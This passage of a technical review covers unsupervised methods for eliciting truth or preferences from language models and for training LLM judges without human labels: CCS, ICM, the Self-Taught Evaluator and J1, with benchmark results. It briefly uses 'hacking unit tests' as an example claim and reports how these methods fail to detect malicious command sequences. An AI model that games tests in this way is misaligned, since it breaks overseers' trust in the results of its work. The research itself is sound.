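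A triplet version adds an item C as a reference point and pushes A and B to different distances from it. A listwise version treats the whole ranking at once. In a list of four items, the probe gives each item four values, and the item with rank 3 should get 1, 1, 1, 0. If every rank occurs once, the first values of the four items add up to 4, the second values to 3, the third to 2 and the fourth to 1. The loss penalises departures from these totals and values far from both 0 and 1.

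On six groups of ranking tasks, these probes beat prompting for two very small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and the triplet version did best on average. With the larger MPT-7B, the probes did at least as well as prompting. Reversing a ranking leaves all three losses unchanged, so, as in CCS, something else has to determine which end of the ranking is the top. The task closest to judging was ordering reviews by stance, which is still quite different from choosing the better of two answers.

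### The prominent-feature objection

Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model other than truth would satisfy the consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. Now define a probe by

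$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

This probe answers "yes" to every question with an even number of words. Its two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero, which is the lowest possible value. All $2^n$ ways of assigning answers to $n$ questions can reach zero loss, so the ambiguity is much worse than not knowing which of two groups is true.

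A companion theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any classifier, we can replace both of the probe's probabilities $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever their answers differ. The new probe gives the classifier's answers and has the same loss as the old one. The theorem requires a symmetric confidence term. The original term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also include $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ in the minimum.

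The theorems imply that a low CCS loss is not itself evidence of truth, but they do not show that training will find the probes they describe. A linear probe, for example, can count words only if the count is already easy to read from the activations. The result of training depends on which features stand out in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" describes an experiment in which researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, about the sentiment of film reviews and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. They trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points and also tried two standard methods that have no consistency loss. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means divides those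 differences into two clusters. Accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50% for all three methods. PCA and k-means mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

A more realistic distraction was the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert everyone copies. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the final word of the prompt. The instruction-tuned model T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, and Alice had to repeat her view several times to have a similar effect.

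In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always answering wrongly when a text is about a company, but did not give her opinion on the text itself. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers on texts about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means kept high accuracy, so the effect was less general than with an explicit opinion.

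Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. In the results of Burns and colleagues, PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from pairing each statement with its opposite, and little from the CCS loss.

Researchers still disagree about whether stronger consistency conditions would help. Farquhar and colleagues expect them to exclude trivial features such as "Banana" but not the beliefs of people the model can imitate. A political group's opinions or a common superstition can be as consistent as the truth. Burns has suggested that a model would contain only a few such features, which people could check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model trained to predict internet text has reason to represent many points of view.

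The objection seems at least as serious for judges. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is consistent, because it picks the same answer in either order and its rankings contain no cycles. If length stands out more in the activations than quality does, a consistency loss does not favour quality.

### Cluster normalisation

"Banana" affects CCS even though it appears in both statements of a pair and should cancel when the probe compares them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models represent some combinations of features separately, such as whether "positive" and "Banana" occur together. These combinations differ between the two statements, so subtraction doesn't remove them.

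To fix this, they average the two activations of each pair, cluster the pairs by these averages, and normalise each cluster separately. Each average combines the activations of one true and one false statement, so the clusters should reflect features such as "Banana" rather than truth. Normalising within the "Banana" cluster then removes what the word adds to the activations.

This raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77%, and that of the PCA method from 51% to 81%, when Mistral-7B was given prompts ending in random words. When the prompts included Alice's explicit opinion, the accuracy of CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but that of PCA rose only from 68% to 69%. Laurito and colleagues found weaker distraction effects than Farquhar and colleagues had, and could not reproduce the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice on the three models they tried.

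Cluster normalisation does not address simulated beliefs. On a set of true and false claims, adding instructions to a fictional Professor Smith raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 76%, and cluster normalisation left both figures almost unchanged. It also did not help much in a later test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), where a professor in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a mathematics problem by stating its numerical answer. This endorsement may be harder to cluster than Alice's opinion, which takes only two fixed forms, because the professor's number changes from problem to problem.

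### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) added a requirement that the labels be coherent as a set, as judged by the pretrained model. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works with text instead of activations. Each example is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", which ICM labels True or False. Developers can then train a judge on these labels.

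Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$ with provisional labels $y_i$. ICM scores the set by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right) - I(D).$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the labels predict one another. For each example, the prompt contains all the other examples with their labels, and the sum adds the log probability that the pretrained model assigns to the remaining label. If each of four labels has a probability of 0.9 given the others, the sum is −0.42. At a probability of 0.6, it is −2.04. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as accepting both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

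Both parts are necessary. A set in which every label is True is highly predictable, and only the count of contradictions penalises it. When Wen and colleagues removed that count, ICM almost always ended with every label True on pairs of assistant responses.

Four claims from the paper show how mutual predictability narrows the choice:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
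3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do 3 and 4, which leaves four consistent sets of labels. Two of these mix a sensible verdict with a strange one, so the labels are hard to predict from one another. The intended set is False, True, False, True. Its reverse is just as consistent and also follows a single rule, which is to mark the more harmful behaviour as "more harmless".

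CCS cannot choose between these last two sets, but ICM can, because its labels are the words "True" and "False", and a pretrained model already assigns a higher probability to "True" after the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying. The choice between the sets therefore comes from pretraining on human text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper on ICM and similar methods, likewise concludes that they work when the pretrained model's prior closely matches the process that generated the data.

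Finding the best set of labels for thousands of examples is computationally infeasible, so ICM searches step by step. It gives eight examples random labels and then repeats the following procedure:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabeled examples with a logical link to a labeled one are much more likely to come up.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
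3. If the new label contradicts an earlier one, try every consistent combination for the two and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the new set if its score is higher than before. If the score is lower by $\delta$, keep it with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting such changes early helps the search escape poor sets of labels. Step 3 also helps, because a correct new label can overturn an earlier mistake. In one test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Wen and colleagues made all of the starting labels wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately. This suggests that the model's predictions, rather than the starting labels, determine whether the final labels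 come out correct or flipped.

### Results on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on solutions to GSM8K arithmetic problems, on answers from TruthfulQA, and on pairs of responses from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for assistants. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task. The table compares the results of fine-tuning on different labels with the results of CCS and of the model without fine-tuning.

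| Task | Untrained model | CCS | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | about 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca pairs | about 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the reference labels are correct answers, and ICM came within about one point of them. Alpaca is the only one of the three tasks that trains a preference judge. Each of its reference labels comes from a single crowdworker, while the test uses the majority vote of four people. ICM predicted that majority better than a model trained on the noisy individual labels did. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that ICM would beat careful labels.

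ICM also did well on a task that people find hard. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five annotators correctly identified the man's post about 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on the correct labels did.

ICM failed when the property it was meant to find was arbitrary. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. No method could have guessed this rule without labels, so the failure reflects missing information more than a defect in the search. ICM can recover a preference only if the pretrained model already associates it with the words of the task.

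### Simpler methods and larger datasets

The benchmark results look less remarkable in light of a January 2026 follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues. They put a few examples with random labels into the prompt, which alone closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between the untrained model and prompting with correct labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of prompting with correct labels. Much of the improvement over the untrained model therefore comes from showing it the format of the task.

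A slightly better method feeds the model's predictions from one round into the prompt for the next and removes contradictions between rounds. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91% to 99% of the gap to fine-tuning on correct labels. The method never computes mutual predictability, though it may increase it indirectly. ICM's elaborate search may add little on these tasks.

Shrivastava and colleagues also increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca to about 30,000 examples. Correct labels then improved accuracy by roughly ten points. Labels from the simple methods mostly brought no gain, and some runs collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Their explanation for the difference is that a few thousand labels mostly bring out what a model can already do, while many more can teach it something new. They did not test ICM at this size.

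The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem, because correct answers leaked into ICM's consistency check. For each question, the check grouped all answers with the same correct label and required ICM to label them alike. For example, one question is about the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and its group of false answers includes London, Rome and Moscow. If ICM labels London false, the check forces it to label the rest of the group false too. ICM therefore used information from the correct labels in reaching 90.9% on TruthfulQA.

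Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM, though they used the published code and Wen and colleagues confirmed the settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search over 256 examples had finished. Someone without correct labels would not know when to stop the search. The search is also slow, since every step needs a prediction for each example labeled so far. With the 70-billion-parameter model, 256 examples took hours on four H200 processors, while the simpler method labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

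### An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet

In the largest test of ICM, Wen and colleagues trained a reward model and then an assistant. A single example of production data can run to thousands of tokens, so the examples don't all fit in one prompt. They instead used a variant that splits the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all parts but one, and relabels the part left out. When two labels contradict each other, the method keeps the one the model is more confident in.

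They labeled 5,000 pairs this way and trained a reward model on them from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. For comparison, they trained another on production-grade human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A reward model from Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants' responses to the prompts in RewardBench. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

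The reward models were less evenly matched than the assistants. On RewardBench, which tests reward models directly, the unsupervised model averaged 79%, below the one trained on 5,000 human labels. The difference was clearest on two difficult subsets, where most of the reward models in the study scored close to chance and the one trained on human labels reached 66%. The assistants' equal scores therefore do not show that the reward models were equally good. Another reward model graded the assistants, and it may have missed some of the same errors.

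ICM had a clearer advantage when human labels were scarce. Using 5,000 pairs and no human labels, it beat training on 512 human labels by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15.2% for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Moral judgments

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice," using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 examples from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments, ICM's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Chat versions of the same models did worse, even with many labeled examples in the prompt.

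On the ETHICS benchmark, ICM improved accuracy more on everyday moral questions than on the utilitarian task, which asks the model to pick the more pleasant of two experiences. For the pretrained Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on everyday questions and from 49% to 60% on the utilitarian task. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 65% to 86% and from 52% to 60%, respectively.

These figures measure agreement with common opinion. ETHICS excludes scenarios on which its annotators disagreed, and most of those annotators came from English-speaking countries. A model trained on a lot of English text has probably seen the same opinions many times, so the property we want the labels to track is largely the same as the most prominent one.

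The test for social bias combines statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, and a model makes an error when it denies a group a right. Pretrained models erred in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. But the correct answer to each statement is the same for every group, so a method that rewards predictable labels will tend to treat the groups alike whether or not it captures anything about morality. Some of the errors may also be accurate descriptions of the rights people have in practice. For example, a model errs if it denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country.

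Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model, starting from 4,000 ICM labels. Its accuracy on held-out moral judgments was between 71.3% and 75.4%, close to that of one trained on human labels. A policy trained against the ICM reward model won 71.7% of comparisons with a policy trained against the human-supervised one. Since the two reward models were about equally accurate, better moral judgment is unlikely to be the whole explanation for such a large win.

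### Tests in which another property stands out more

In all the successful cases so far, the wanted property was probably also the one that stood out most to the model. Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which another property stood out more, and tested CCS, PCA and several related methods on Llama 3.1 models. They did not run ICM. As a stand-in, they fed predictions back into the prompt, which takes less compute.

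Their mildest distractions were irrelevant features in one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. Writing one solution in a different tense reduced accuracy by less than two points for most methods, and adding unusual punctuation reduced it by less than five. When a professor in the prompt endorsed a randomly chosen solution, accuracy fell by more than ten points for most methods. The drop in accuracy seems to depend on how much the distraction stands out.

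Natural distractions did more harm. LIAR is a dataset of political statements rated by fact-checkers. Although the prompt specified factual correctness, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions. On a set of online comments, the prompt specified sexually explicit content, but most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. The stand-in for ICM did better than the rest on this dataset. These methods therefore did not reliably find the wanted property even when the prompt stated it.

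Canavan and colleagues also mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the arithmetic and undecided about the politics. No method came close to this, and most were about as confident about the politics as about the arithmetic. In their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers report that the stand-in for ICM marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Such labels are consistent and easy to predict from one another, so they would probably score well on ICM's objective.

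These failures would be hard to notice in practice, because the methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels to compare with. In their experiments, Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to decide which side of an unsupervised probe meant "true", so the reported scores are somewhat too high.

In their last test, the methods had to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. Only one method, a probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, achieved an AUROC above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

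## The Self-Taught Evaluator: a judge trained on deliberately worse answers

Internal Coherence Maximization labels existing answers. The alternative is to build each pair so that the better answer is known in advance. The Self-Taught Evaluator, which Meta published in August 2024, is the best-known judge trained this way.

### RLCD: prompting for good and bad behaviour

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) built pairs by giving a model the same conversation twice, each time with a short note before the assistant's reply. One note described a harmless response and the other a harmful one. They labeled the reply to the first prompt as chosen and the reply to the second as rejected, without any further check. They kept the prompts otherwise as similar as possible so that the replies would differ mainly in harmfulness.

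The RLCD paper compares its method with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model writes two answers to the same ordinary prompt and then scores them. Those two answers are often about equally good, so the scores are mostly noise. RLCD's pairs differ more in quality, which makes the labels more accurate but the comparisons easier.

When the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model generated the pairs, the RLCD reward model agreed with human labels on 64.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 52.4% of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 60.6% and 35.6% for RLAIF. Since 52.4% is barely better than guessing, this reward model learned little from the constructed labels about which answers people consider harmless.

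The advantage of constructed labels also shrank as the model improved. Yang and colleagues had the model relabel RLCD's answers by scoring them, then trained a second policy on the new labels. On story outlines, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on constructed labels 88.8% of the time when LLaMA-7B generated the data, but only 36.4% when LLaMA-30B did. Constructed labels seem most useful when a model can write a bad answer more reliably than it can recognise one.

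### Answering a different question

The Self-Taught Evaluator avoids asking for a bad answer. Its rejected answers are good answers to the wrong question. For each request, Wang and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Mixtral 8×22B Instruct, an open chat model, writes an ordinary answer, which becomes the chosen one.
2. Mixtral changes the request into a closely related one with a different meaning and answers that as well as it can. This becomes the rejected answer to the original request.
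3. The current judge reads the original request and both answers, in random order, and writes 15 verdicts with reasons.
4. If any of the verdicts pick the chosen answer, the researchers keep one of them at random. Otherwise they discard the example.
5. They fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the kept verdicts, and the resulting judge writes the verdicts for the next round.

Every round starts from the original Llama model, so only the verdicts carry over from one round to the next. As the judge improves, it judges more of the harder examples correctly, so the training set grows.

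In an invented example, the original request is "My recipe uses 300 g of rice for four people. How much do I need for six?" The chosen answer is 450 g, at 75 g per person. The altered request is "How many people would 600 g feed?", and its answer, eight people, becomes the rejected answer to the original request. A kept verdict might include the explanation that the chosen answer gives the amount of rice and the rejected one does not.

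The training loss is the ordinary language-model loss on the kept verdict $v$, given the request $x$ and the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_A, y_B).$$

The contrast is between the two answers in the prompt. The loss itself is not contrastive, because each verdict contributes to it separately. Unlike Con-J, the Self-Taught Evaluator is not trained on verdicts that picked the wrong answer.

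Asking a model directly for a bad answer also works, but less well. After one round, a judge trained on these answers scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for one trained on answers to altered requests. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that deliberately bad answers are often obviously bad, while an answer to an altered request is as fluent as the chosen one.

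### Results against human labels

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same model in the same way on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human-annotated examples. The table shows accuracy in percent, measured for MT-Bench as agreement with human raters. The last column shows the third round with human labels, which had the best overall score.

| Test | Untrained Llama | Synthetic pairs, round 1 | Synthetic pairs, round 5 | HelpSteer2 labels, round 1 | HelpSteer2 labels, round 3 |
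|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4 | 83.9 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| Chat | 97.6 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 96.9 | 95.0 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 69.0 | 84.2 | 70.0 | 74.2 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| MT-Bench | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.9 | – | – |
| HelpSteer2 validation set | 65.5 | 68.4 | 71.0 | – | – |

The paper's main comparison is between a judge trained for five rounds without human labels, which scored 88.3%, and one trained for a single round with them, which scored 85.6%. After one round each, the judge trained on human labels scored 1.7 points higher. With repeated training it reached 87.0%, 1.3 points below the judge trained on synthetic pairs.

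That lead comes entirely from Chat Hard. Averaged over the other three sections, the Self-Taught Evaluator scores 89.7%, while the judge trained with human labels scores 90.8% after one round and 91.3% after three. The Self-Taught Evaluator trails most in reasoning, even though Mixtral had classified all its training requests as reasoning. Its accuracy in that section rose from 78.5% to 81.0% over five rounds, while the judge trained with human labels reached 86.7% after one.

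On MT-Bench, agreement with human raters rose by about one point in the first round and not at all after that. Agreement with HelpSteer2's human labels rose more, by 5.5 points. The final judge's accuracy still depended on the order of the answers. On RewardBench, it was 85.5% when the better answer came first and 91.1% when it came second.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with altered requests. One round of training on correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K arithmetic problems raised the safety score from 69.2% to 79.4%, although those pairs contain nothing about safety. Llama-3-70B-Instruct could probably already judge safety better than its initial score showed, and training it to write verdicts of any kind seems to have elicited that ability.

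### The easy-negative problem

In the rice example, a judge can reject "eight people" without doing any arithmetic, because the question asks for a weight. If the rejected answer were "75 g per person, so 425 g", the judge would have to multiply 75 by 6. If every rejected answer is off-target, a judge can get every training pair right by checking only whether an answer addresses the request, so training on these labels doesn't reward checking the calculation as well.

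The pairs can still be hard to judge, because both answers are fluent and come from the same model, so the judge can't choose by polish. Many judges struggle with this kind of comparison. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced *LLMBar*, a benchmark in which some of the hardest pairs include an answer to a related but different instruction, sometimes written by a stronger model to make it more attractive. Judges based on ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat did worse than guessing on the benchmark's adversarial pairs.

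RewardBench's Chat Hard section includes pairs from LLMBar, so the 25-point gain there partly reflects training on the same kind of pair as the test. The gain is still a real improvement in a useful skill, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can find a subtle error in an answer that does address the question.

Later tests of the Self-Taught Evaluator gave mixed results. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a version that scores 90.0% on RewardBench with the untrained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper also introduced FollowBenchEval, a test in which one model writes both answers and only one answer meets all the constraints in the request, such as a word limit. The Self-Taught Evaluator judged 46.8% of the 205 pairs correctly in both orders, and the untrained model 44.4%, a difference of five pairs. On requests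 with five constraints, the Self-Taught Evaluator scored lower than the untrained model, with 36.4% compared with 42.4%. It also scored slightly lower on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with checkable answers, with 48.3% compared with 50.3%.

By contrast, the Self-Taught Evaluator scored 73.6% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges detect small differences in content despite differences in style. This was 8.7 points above the untrained model. Training on off-target answers apparently helps a judge assess content, but the benefit does not extend reliably to constraints and reasoning errors.

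### When the worse answer is not worse

Altering a request can also change the answer too little to make it worse. In an example from the paper's appendix, the request is for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers give the same formula, steps and result of 35%, but one calls it the "percentage difference" and the other the "percentage increase". The judge rates both answers correct and clear, then picks the first because its term is supposedly more specific.

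The filter on verdicts hardly protects against such pairs. If the judge picks the intended answer with probability $q$ each time, the chance of finding at least one matching verdict among 15 is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{15}.$$

For two equally good answers, $q$ is about 0.5, and the chance that at least one of the 15 verdicts agrees with the label is 99.997%. Even if the label is wrong and the judge rejects it nine times out of ten, the chance is still 79%. The researchers then train the judge on the one verdict that happened to agree, including the reasons given for it. Requiring most of the 15 verdicts to agree would remove more bad labels, but also many of the hard pairs that are most useful for training the judge.

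### The remaining human inputs

Besides writing the requests and tuning the Llama chat model that the training starts from, people shaped the judge in several ways:

- The researchers decided to keep only requests in the reasoning category.
- Mixtral's developers had already tuned it to follow instructions.
- The judge's prompt, which comes from MT-Bench, lists qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and instructs the judge to ignore length.
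- The prompt for altering requests reflects the researchers' decision about what makes an answer worse.

"Self-taught" is also slightly misleading because Mixtral wrote the answer pairs and the first round of verdicts. When Llama did both, the first-round score on RewardBench was 81.4% instead of 83.9%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a starting model whose judgments already match human preferences reasonably well.

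Human labels can also enter when researchers choose which checkpoint, or saved version of a model, to report. Wang and colleagues chose by accuracy and position bias on "the held out set", but did not specify where its labels came from. If it consisted of synthetic pairs, the choice used no human labels. In a separate experiment that mixed synthetic and human data, they selected checkpoints using HelpSteer2's human-labeled validation set. Choosing among a few checkpoints probably adds much less information than training on thousands of labels, but a strict claim to use no human labels should cover this step too.

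### J1 adds pairs with known answers

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of work by training a judge with reinforcement learning. It uses about 22,000 pairs that Saha and colleagues had assembled for an earlier judge, EvalPlanner. About 17,000 are the Self-Taught Evaluator's altered-request pairs. The other 5,000 come from MATH, a collection of competition problems, where the chosen solution reaches the known answer and the rejected one does not. The MATH pairs need an answer key but no preference labels, and they add wrong answers that address the question, which the altered-request pairs lack.

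For each pair, J1 writes five verdicts and receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each verdict's reward. If three of the five are correct, the average is 0.6, so each correct verdict gets a signal of +0.4 and each wrong one −0.6, before scaling. Wrong verdicts therefore contribute to training, as they do in Con-J. If all five are correct, every signal is zero, and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

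The table compares J1 with EvalPlanner, which used the same pairs but trained with DPO on correct and incorrect verdicts. Both started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One part of the PPE benchmark is based on checkable answers, and another is based on votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models.

| Test | Untrained model | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
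| RM-Bench | 69.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2% | 65.4% | 69.3% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.3% |

J1 gained 17 points on FollowBenchEval, where the Self-Taught Evaluator had gained almost nothing. J1's largest gain in the checkable part of PPE was on MATH problems, from 73.1% to 86.0%. This fits the idea that the Self-Taught Evaluator was limited by a lack of subtly wrong answers in its training data, although J1 also used a different training method. Saha and colleagues provide some further support, since a version of EvalPlanner trained on only 2,500 MATH problems, with no altered requests, reached 90.5% on RewardBench.

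Agreement with human votes barely changed, as happened with the Self-Taught Evaluator on MT-Bench. Votes on open-ended answers depend partly on tone, length and taste, and neither kind of constructed pair contains information about those. Human votes are also noisy, which limits how high any judge can score.

Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of J1 to report by its accuracy on RewardBench, so its score there may be somewhat too high. This choice also relied on a labeled benchmark, even though the training pairs were synthetic.

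J1 tests two remedies for position bias. The first rewards the judge only when it is right in both orders. For the 8-billion-parameter J1 model, this reduced the share of PPE's checkable pairs on which the verdict changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. The second trains a judge to score one answer at a time from 0 to 10. It still learns from pairs, and is rewarded when the chosen answer gets the higher score. Order can't affect this judge, but it gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of pairs. When ties and changed verdicts are counted as errors, the single-answer judge was right on 53.8% of pairs, compared with 43.9% for the best pairwise version.

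### Majority votes and answer keys in a vision-language judge

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two kinds of pair to train a judge for questions about images. The starting model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, writes the answers, the worse answers and the verdicts itself.

For open-ended questions, the model inserts errors into one of its answers, such as a wrong number or colour, while keeping the style and length. For questions with short answers, it generates 16 answers. The most common answer becomes the chosen one if it occurs at least five times, and a random different answer becomes the rejected one. The researchers keep a pair for training only if the current judge picks the intended answer regardless of which answer is shown first, which is a stricter filter than the Self-Taught Evaluator's.

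After four rounds, the judge's accuracy had risen from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench and from 49.9% to 53.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. These are pairwise tests, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on hallucinations (descriptions of things that are not in the image) rose from 30.4% to 51.4%. Much of the improvement therefore only brought the judge up to chance level, and the final judge is still weak. Accuracy on safety judgments barely improved, from 31.7% to 32.9%, and the researchers point out that none of the pairs they constructed contained harmful content.

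Inserted errors can also be easy to spot. In the paper's example, the original answer describes glass towers reflecting the afternoon sun, while the altered answer describes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 stories, whose brick walls absorb the evening moonlight. A judge could reject the altered answer without looking at the image.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the majority vote was a good substitute for an answer key. They trained a second judge on pairs in which the chosen answer had to match the dataset's correct answer and the rejected one had to differ from it. The judge trained on majority votes did better by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions and 9.5% on Multimodal RewardBench's questions with short answers.

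The advantage of majority-vote pairs over answer-key pairs is surprising, because the majority is sometimes wrong and the key should not be. Part of the advantage came from having more data. More of the majority-vote pairs passed the filter, and the advantage shrank when the researchers cut that set to the size of the answer-key set. To explain the rest, they suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, such as style, but that could happen with either kind of pair. Another possibility is that the model tends to understand questions with a clear majority well, so its reasons are more often sound. The result covers one small model and does not show that majority votes are generally more accurate than answer keys. On questions where the model usually makes the same mistake, a majority vote labels the mistake as the better answer.

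Developers who already have good reference answers can avoid that risk. In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) treat the answer from an existing image dataset as the best one and have a model create worse copies by adding a plausible mistake, such as a misread sign or a wrong calculation. The reference answer only has to be better than these copies. This method gives closer comparisons than altering the request does, but somebody must first have written the reference answers.

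### Counterfactual pairs for small judges

The most direct way to address the easy-negative problem is to make the two answers differ only in the property being judged. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (October 2026), Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues do this for judges that read one answer and decide whether it meets a single criterion, such as containing no hallucination. They contrast their pairs with the Self-Taught Evaluator's, whose rejected answers are worse in general without failing a specific criterion.

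The researchers start from answers that already have a yes-or-no label. For each one, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, then compares the two answers in both orders, and the researchers keep the pair only if both verdicts match the intended labels. They then fine-tune Qwen3-8B on the single answers and the pairs together. The method still needs the original labels, and two much larger models help build the data.

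The trained judge averaged 90.4 out of 100 across six criteria on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the yes and no classes equal weight. Training on single answers alone gave 87.9. The gain was largest for hallucination, from 94.9 to 99.6, and smallest for whether an answer gives away unsafe information, from 88.6 to 89.6.

Training on pairs alone gave 75.9, little better than the untrained model's 74.5. A pair shows which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good enough to pass. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same limitation.

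Zangooei and colleagues also explain why they train on both kinds of data at once instead of training two models and averaging their weights, as some earlier judges did. Consider one direction in the space of the model's weights. Let $\theta_1$ be the best position for single answers and $\theta_2$ the best for pairs, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ measure how sharply each loss rises away from its best position. If a share $w$ of the data consists of single answers, joint training settles at approximately

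$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{w h_1 \theta_1 + (1-w) h_2 \theta_2}{w h_1 + (1-w) h_2}.$$

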